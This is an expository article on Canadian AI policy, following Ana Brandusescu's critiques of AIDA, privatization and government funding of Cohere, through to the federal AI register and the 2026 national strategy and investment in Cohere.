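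In June 2023, twelve organisations and a group of researchers, including Stevens, criticised the government's reply in LEAF's *Joint Letter of Concern regarding the government’s response to the ETHI Report*. They objected that the government had not properly addressed the moratorium and that it relied too heavily on its directive for automated decisions, which exempts national security systems. The House debated the committee's report in October 2024, when opposition members complained that the government's bill still did not address facial recognition, according to openparliament.ca (2024).

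### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The government introduced that bill, C-27, in June 2022. It combined a new privacy law for businesses with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), Canada's first attempt at a general AI law. AIDA would have required companies to assess "high-impact" AI systems for risks of harm and bias, reduce those risks, and publish a plain-language description of each system. It would also have let the minister order audits, impose fines, and make a company stop using a system. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations.

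Brandusescu testified on AIDA to the House industry committee on 7 December 2023, drawing on a brief she had written with Sieber. They developed the brief into their 2025 commentary in the journal *Data & Policy*. In both, they called AIDA a missed opportunity for shared prosperity, by which they meant spreading the gains from innovation across society instead of leaving them with the AI industry. They identified four problems.

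**Reliance on public trust.** The preamble of Bill C-27 described trust in the digital economy as key to growth and to a more inclusive and prosperous Canada. Brandusescu and Sieber replied that trust does not guarantee anyone a share of the proceeds, and that more data can mean more surveillance. They cited a poll in which 54% of Canadians rejected AI innovation and 17% embraced it. The government answered that enforceable rules would give people good reason to trust AI. That is a reasonable aim for a safety law, and a preamble creates no duties. Brandusescu and Sieber are right that AIDA had no way to distribute the gains from AI, but taxes and competition law may be better tools for that.

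**ISED as promoter and regulator.** ISED, the federal industry department, drafted AIDA and would have overseen it. The department also funded AI companies and had a mandate to make Canadian industry more competitive. AIDA provided for an AI and Data Commissioner, but the minister would have appointed the commissioner and decided which powers to delegate.

Brandusescu and Sieber compared this arrangement with nuclear regulation. In the best-known example, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress divided its functions in the 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency now recommends that safety regulators be independent. AI differs from nuclear power in many ways, but in both cases a regulator with a stake in an industry's growth may regulate it too leniently. In the commentary, Brandusescu and Sieber do not identify a decision in which ISED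 did so. But ISED never had the chance to enforce AIDA, because it never came into force, and the argument for an independent regulator does not depend on past misconduct.

The government held no public consultation on AIDA before introducing it. In 2018, four years before the bill, ISED had held 30 round tables with 580 participants, but they were about its broader digital strategy. After introducing Bill C-27, it held more than 300 invitation-only meetings, of which only nine (about 3%) were with members of civil society. Brandusescu and Sieber took this count from the researcher Andrew Clement's preliminary analysis of ISED's own list of meetings. The meetings covered the whole bill, including its privacy provisions, so the figures do not show how much time went to AIDA, but civil society's share of the meetings on AIDA alone is unlikely to have been much higher.

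Brandusescu and Sieber criticized the bill for leaving out workers' rights. They were concerned about employees under surveillance, freelancers whose work companies use to train AI, and data workers abroad, such as Kenyans who review traumatic material for large technology companies. In autumn 2023, the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, partly addressed these concerns by proposing amendments that listed types of high-impact system, including AI used in decisions about hiring, pay and dismissal. Brandusescu and Sieber wrote that the amendments also failed to address workers' rights, but they cited a brief from June 2023, before Champagne proposed the amendments. Their criticism holds up better for gig workers and workers outside Canada, whom the amendments did little to protect.

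### Recommendations and revisions

Brandusescu and Sieber made three recommendations for a future AI law: accountability for the public and private sectors, stronger workers' rights, and public participation at every stage of legislation.

For accountability, they wanted departments outside ISED to lead the drafting and a separate body to monitor compliance. Independent auditors would examine AI systems from the inside and test them with different data. Companies would pay part of their profits into a trust to fund the audits, and post bonds to cover possible harm, as mining companies do for waste. On workers' rights, they proposed making class actions easier and removing barriers to workers' councils and to "data unions", which would represent people whose data companies use. They also wanted Canada to exclude companies involved in human rights abuses abroad. For participation, they proposed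 a legal right to take part in decisions about developing and using AI. Independent audits are the most practical of these ideas. The trust and bonds would need much more detail, including how much companies would pay and who would decide when a company had caused harm.

Brandusescu told the committee that public consultation was "absent", whereas the article calls it insufficient and includes Clement's count. The article adds the audits, bonds and data unions, and omits protection for whistle-blowers and the explicit mention of Palantir. It also credits the Writers Guild of America with winning limits on AI in film and television, which Brandusescu's testimony had attributed to the actors' union.

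A more important correction concerns Brandusescu's statement to the committee that data workers in Kenya had sued Meta and that "The Supreme Court ruled in their favour." The claim about the ruling appears to be wrong. The rulings the workers had won by then came from Kenya's employment court, which had allowed a case against Meta to go ahead but had not decided whether the company was liable. The article reports only that workers sued.

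### The end of AIDA

Some experts, including Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who founded Mila, wanted Parliament to pass AIDA quickly. They argued that AI was advancing faster than legislation, and that the government could fill in and update the details through regulations. Clement took the opposite view in a submission titled "No AIDA is better than this AIDA". Brandusescu and Sieber asked for a complete redraft, which would have taken longer than amending the bill.

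AIDA died on 6 January 2025, when the government prorogued Parliament. Brandusescu and Sieber were revising their article at the time and added the argument that AIDA's missed opportunities had delayed it so long that it died. That delay is only part of the explanation. Prorogation also ended 25 other bills, and some companies opposed AIDA because they thought it too strict. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy*, some in the industry feared that it would be more restrictive than the EU's AI Act. A bill that met all of Brandusescu and Sieber's demands would probably have faced even more resistance from business.

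The next government consulted more widely. More than 11,000 people took part in its 30-day consultation on a new AI strategy in autumn 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the strategy on 4 June 2026 and promised new legislation over the following five years, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026).

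The government does not plan to replace AIDA with another general AI law. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) expects it to address AI through several narrower bills, including ones on privacy and online safety. The government introduced the privacy bill, C-36, on 15 June, according to Etemad (2026) in *SCITUS*. A privacy law could address some of the problems that Stevens and Brandusescu identified in 2021, such as the lack of protection for biometric information. But privacy and online safety bills are unlikely to create an independent AI regulator or the workers' rights that Brandusescu and Sieber wanted.

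## Privatization and public AI: work from 2024 to 2026

AIDA was the most ambitious of Canada's attempts to govern AI, but federal and provincial governments had also started dozens of programmes, strategies and directives. Brandusescu reviewed 84 of them with Blair Attard-Frost and Kelly Lyons of the University of Toronto in *The Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Canada* (Attard-Frost, Brandusescu and Lyons, 2024), using web content about each initiative. They called the review semi-systematic, meaning that it followed a set method without trying to find everything. They looked at what kind of measure each initiative was and which area it was meant to affect.

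Most of the initiatives were programmes, policies and strategic plans, and concentrated on industry and innovation, the production and use of technology, AI research, and public administration. Few were ethics statements or standards. Governments also paid little attention to social and workforce services, AI education and training, and digital infrastructure. Attard-Frost (2024) drew a more critical conclusion from the same review in *Rethinking AI Governance*, the slides for a talk that September: governments often assumed, without clear evidence, that the gains from AI in industry would spread to everyone else.

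A count like this gives every initiative the same weight, so the $125 million Pan-Canadian strategy and Ontario's trial version of a set of ethical principles would each count as one. Because web pages describe what governments intend rather than what they achieve, the review can show where official attention went but not whether any of the initiatives worked. The three researchers recommended that governments set measures of success and publish results, work more directly with the public, and launch a new initiative for a more unified national approach. Brandusescu had already criticised the lack of a government-wide strategy in 2021.

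### The Balsillie fellowship

Brandusescu was a Balsillie Scholar from October 2024 to April 2025. According to the Balsillie School, she planned to build a model of AI governance across cities, provinces and the federal government, focusing on the role of cities. She also wanted to identify where power is concentrated geographically and how privatization happens when governments use chatbots. Such a model could be useful for cases like Clearview, which involved local police, provincial disclosure rules and a federal privacy law.

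During the fellowship, she was also in the public interest AI working group of the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. She later wrote the article *AI Countergovernance: Lessons Learned from Canada and Paris* with Attard-Frost, David Gray Widder and Christelle Tessono for the website Tech Policy Press. Attard-Frost had earlier written an essay titled "Countergovernance", and has called for people to imagine AI governance outside industry and the state.

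The main publication after the fellowship was a September 2025 policy paper. It deals mostly with federal policy and does not contain the planned model.

### Governance by AI

In *Challenging Privatization in Governance by AI*, Brandusescu (2025) distinguished governance *of* AI, or making rules for the technology, from governance *by* AI, or handing decisions and work over to it. She argued that large technology companies were moving governments from governance of AI to governance by AI. These companies influence the rules, sell the systems, and profit when those systems replace public servants. In her view, this weakens democratic oversight, because the public can hold an official to account more easily than a company's software.

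Privatization and automation can happen separately, but the paper treats them almost as a single process. A department can build its own system and use it to decide benefit claims, which is governance by AI without a private supplier. It can also buy a commercial chatbot and use it only to tidy up emails. Brandusescu's policy proposals mostly concern suppliers, so they would do less about systems that departments build themselves.

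The first part of Brandusescu's three-part argument is about workers and the environment. AI companies rely on people in poorer countries to label data and remove disturbing material, often through contractors such as Sama, which worked for Meta in Kenya. She wrote that these workers see traumatic content for hours, with very low pay and no support for their well-being. She also described opposition to data centres in places short of water, and cited the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation's objection that a proposed $70 billion data centre in Alberta would infringe its treaty rights.

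Some of her claims about labour are stronger than her evidence. She wrote that Sama "engaged in forced labour, human trafficking and union busting", but her sources are reports on a lawsuit alleging this. She also wrote that Meta, Tesla, X and Google had laid off thousands of people because of automation. Her source is a running list of technology industry layoffs, which is good evidence of job losses but not of their cause.

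Brandusescu argues that AI companies increasingly work with military and security agencies, and that governments fund these companies without limiting whom they work with. Her main example is Cohere, a Toronto company that makes large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) for businesses and governments. In December 2024, the federal government announced $240 million to help Cohere obtain computing capacity. The same month, the news site TechCrunch reported that Cohere was quietly working with Palantir, whose customers could use Cohere's models through Palantir's Foundry software.

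Brandusescu objected because of Palantir's record, including its work for ICE. She also claimed that Palantir's platform helps automate battlefield decisions in Gaza, citing a 2025 report by a UN special rapporteur. She did not show that Cohere's models had contributed to any of these harms, or that the $240 million had paid for the partnership. Her policy point does not depend on either, because a government that pays a company hundreds of millions of dollars can reasonably ask who the company's partners are.

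### Cohere, Element AI and North

Brandusescu ended the argument with foreign takeovers, comparing Cohere with two earlier Canadian companies that had received federal money and were later sold to American ones.

| Company | Federal support | Outcome by September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| North (smart glasses) | Up to $48 million | Google bought it in 2020 |
| Element AI (AI tools for business) | $20 million | ServiceNow, a US software company, bought it in 2020 for a reported $230 million |
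| Cohere (language models) | $240 million for computing capacity | Still independent |

She concluded that the government does too little to keep publicly funded intellectual property in Canada. The sales of North and Element AI support this, but they do not show that stricter conditions would have helped. According to the newspaper headline she quoted, Element AI's founders "saw value mostly wiped out", so the company was already in trouble. A ban on selling it abroad might have kept its technology in Canada, but might also have left the company without a buyer. Two companies are also a small sample, and she chose them because they had been sold.

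The comparison also conflicts somewhat with the rest of the paper. If Cohere's links with Palantir are the problem, keeping Cohere Canadian does not solve it, because a Canadian-owned company can sell to the same customers as an American one.

### Recommendations

Brandusescu made five groups of recommendations:

- Attach conditions to public investment in AI companies, with clear goals and measures of success. Require government to disclose all trials of AI software and the companies behind them, possibly in a public registry.
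- Draw up a list of companies directly linked to or complicit in human rights abuses, and remove Palantir from the AI Source List.
- Make algorithmic impact assessments mandatory for all companies operating in Canada, and turn the federal directive on automated decisions into law.
- Put companies' ethical frameworks under independent oversight, and have bodies such as the International Labour Organization coordinate protection for AI workers across borders.
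- Discuss failed public investments openly, including what Canada loses when foreign companies buy its start-ups.

Disclosing software trials is the easiest proposal to put into practice, and she had been calling for it since the Clearview affair. The list of companies would need much more detail, because she did not say who would compile it, how strong the evidence would have to be, or how a company could appeal.

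Requiring every company to complete assessments would go much further than AIDA, whose requirement applied to high-impact systems. As written, the proposal could cover a shop that uses a chatbot to answer questions about its opening hours. The federal questionnaire would also need rewriting for businesses, because it was designed for departments that make decisions about the public. A threshold based on risk would make the proposal more workable.

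### Water and economic growth

To illustrate AI's environmental impact, Brandusescu wrote that a 100-word email generated by ChatGPT uses 519 millilitres of water. She cites Li, Yang, Islam and Ren's *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2025), which gives a far lower estimate for GPT-3, an older model, of about 500 millilitres for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses, or 10 to 50 millilitres each. The 519-millilitre figure comes from a 2024 article in the *Washington Post*, which worked with researchers at the University of California, Riverside, to estimate GPT-4's water use.

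Newer estimates are lower still. In August 2025, Google put the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant at 0.26 millilitres, counting water used at data centres but not water used to generate their electricity. The estimates cover different models and response lengths and use different methods, so none gives a universal figure for water use per email. Brandusescu's concern about data centres in dry areas depends on how much water a particular site takes from the local supply, not on these figures.

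She also wrote that chatbots "have not produced measurable economic growth", citing Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), which linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to employment records. The study found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time.

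This is strong evidence on early chatbots and pay. It also undermines another of Brandusescu's claims, that AI is displacing labour, because workers' hours and earnings had not changed. But the study did not measure economic growth, and its surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before companies and governments widely adopted AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks instead of only answering questions. It therefore cannot settle how AI is affecting the economy in 2026. According to BetaKit, the federal government's 2026 strategy aims to raise GDP by 3% ($200 billion) through higher productivity, but this is only a target.

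### Cohere inside the government

Since Brandusescu's paper came out, Cohere has become a supplier to the federal government as well as a recipient of its funding. In August 2025, two federal ministers signed a non-binding agreement with the company to explore uses for its products. According to *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere's tech for its internal AI assistant* (Hemmadi, 2026), the company's first publicly disclosed federal contract followed in November. Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, paid $339,000 for a one-year licence to use a Cohere model in CANChat, the government's in-house chatbot. About 11,500 employees had signed up for CANChat by February 2026. They could also choose models from Meta, Google and OpenAI, so the government did not depend on Cohere for this service.

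A larger deployment in April made ISED, the department that drafted AIDA, a major customer of Cohere. In *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department*, Hemmadi (2026) reported that up to 1,400 of ISED's roughly 5,900 employees would get Cohere's workplace platform, North, to search, summarise and draft documents, support decisions and automate tasks. Neither side disclosed the price.

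The history of this deal supports Brandusescu's call for a registry of trials. Cohere demonstrated the platform at an ISED workshop in May 2025, and the department's IT unit then tested it, almost a year before the deployment became public. There is no sign that anyone broke the rules. But a record of contracts alone would not have included the workshop, the tests or the ministers' agreement, which took place while outsiders could still have influenced the decision.

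The deal is weaker evidence for governance by AI. Most of the planned uses help staff with office work, though "decision support" could cover anything from finding a document to recommending who gets a grant. Public-service unions have raised concerns about AI's effect on their members' jobs. At the provincial level, Quebec signed an exploratory agreement with Cohere in June 2026 on AI in its public service (McLauchlan, 2026, *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government*).

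### The federal AI register

In November 2025, two months after Brandusescu's paper, the federal government released its first register of the AI systems it uses or is developing. In 2022, she had asked the House ethics committee for a public registry. In *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), Das, Tessono and colleagues analysed all 409 entries. They sorted the systems by user, developer, status and data, then examined how departments described the systems' uncertainty and the role of staff.

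The register gives some idea of how far governance by AI has gone. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, and many search, translate or summarise text. Officials formally keep the power to decide. Other systems influence decisions about people more directly. The border agency, for example, uses one that draws on 28 banks of personal information to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The register has almost no information about how officers check the system's results.

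Departments built 43% of the systems themselves and got 38% from outside vendors, which complicates Brandusescu's account of privatization. Microsoft was the largest vendor, with 46 systems, which supports her concern about foreign suppliers. Das and colleagues cite her 2025 talk on "the Myth of Sovereign AI" when they argue that reliance on outside tools undermines Canada's claims to technological independence.

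The register has large gaps. It covers only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies, and nearly a quarter of its entries do not specify what data the system uses. It does not name Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa applications, although the government may have listed it under another description. Few entries refer to a completed Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Das and colleagues also cite a separate count of 303 automated government tools, only 4% of which had a published assessment. The government would have to get its own departments to complete and publish these assessments before extending them to every company in Canada.

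The register partly meets Brandusescu's demand for information about trials, because it lists some pilots, including tests of legal research software. But the fields that Das and colleagues describe do not include the price or whether a trial was free.

They examined what departments wrote, not how staff use the systems, so a missing description of training does not mean that nobody was trained. Classifying the entries also required judgment, and they did not measure how consistently different researchers would do it. Tessono had written the countergovernance article with Brandusescu, so the agreement between that article and this study is not fully independent support for either.

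### The 2026 strategy and the stake in Cohere

The national AI strategy that Prime Minister Carney launched in June 2026 contains $2.3 billion in spending. Earlier federal budgets had provided about a third as much for the Pan-Canadian strategy, about $743 million according to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

| Programme | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
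| Compute Access Fund | 700 |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund, including some equity investments | 500 |
| Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative | 500 |
| First "AI mission", to improve health | 200 |
| Commercialization through the three national AI institutes | 130 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 |
| Creative Technology Program | 50 |

These add up to $2.13 billion. About 86% is for computing, growth capital, the regional initiative and commercialization, which mainly help companies develop, sell or adopt AI. The Safety Institute gets about 2%. This continues the emphasis on industry that Attard-Frost, Brandusescu and Lyons found in their review, although the large sum for computing addresses one of the gaps they identified.

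The strategy also makes the government an "anchor customer" for Canadian AI companies. The law firm BLG (2026) expects suppliers to face governance requirements through public contracts before any law imposes them. Those requirements could achieve some of what Brandusescu wanted from mandatory assessments, but only for companies that sell to the government.

In October, Carney announced the largest investment yet in a single AI company, up to $1.6 billion for a stake in Cohere. This is more than all the grants and contributions Brandusescu counted for 2007 to 2020. Potter (2026), in *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*, reported that the investment was part of a funding round that Cohere said could reach $7 billion. Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, put the company's value at $36 billion, so the full investment would buy roughly 4%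 of it.

There is a good case for backing a domestic company. Cohere's customers can run its models on their own computers, which gives a government more control over sensitive data. Relying on foreign suppliers carries political risk. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026, other countries worried that Washington had a "kill switch" over AI, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. Canadian companies may sell to foreign ones partly because they lack capital at home, in which case public investment could prevent the takeovers that Brandusescu criticised. Unlike a grant, a stake also gives the public a share of any profit.

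So far, Cohere's path looks quite different from those of North and Element AI, as it has itself started buying companies abroad. It announced a merger with Germany's Aleph Alpha in April 2026 (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*) and bought the Czech cybersecurity company Aisle in October (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*).

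Even with public backing, Canada depends on foreign technology. Cohere's models run on chips from Nvidia, a US company that also invests in Cohere. Some Canadian technology executives oppose the government favouring any company. Shelby Austin, who runs the software company Arteria AI, said that Canada should "let the market decide who's going to be successful".

The government attached conditions to the investment, as Brandusescu had asked it to do in such cases. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists at least 1,000 new technical jobs and $1.7 billion for computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030. Cohere must also remain incorporated and headquartered in Canada and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government will pay in stages and receive regular reports on the company's progress.

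These conditions are mostly about economic benefits. A foreign owner could still keep Cohere incorporated and headquartered in Canada, and a stake of about 4% would not normally be enough to stop a sale. The announcement includes no commitment to publish the progress reports and no limits on Cohere's partners. Brandusescu does not appear to have commented publicly on the investment, or to have published anything else in 2026, but her 2025 objection still applies because the announced terms would allow Cohere to continue working with Palantir.
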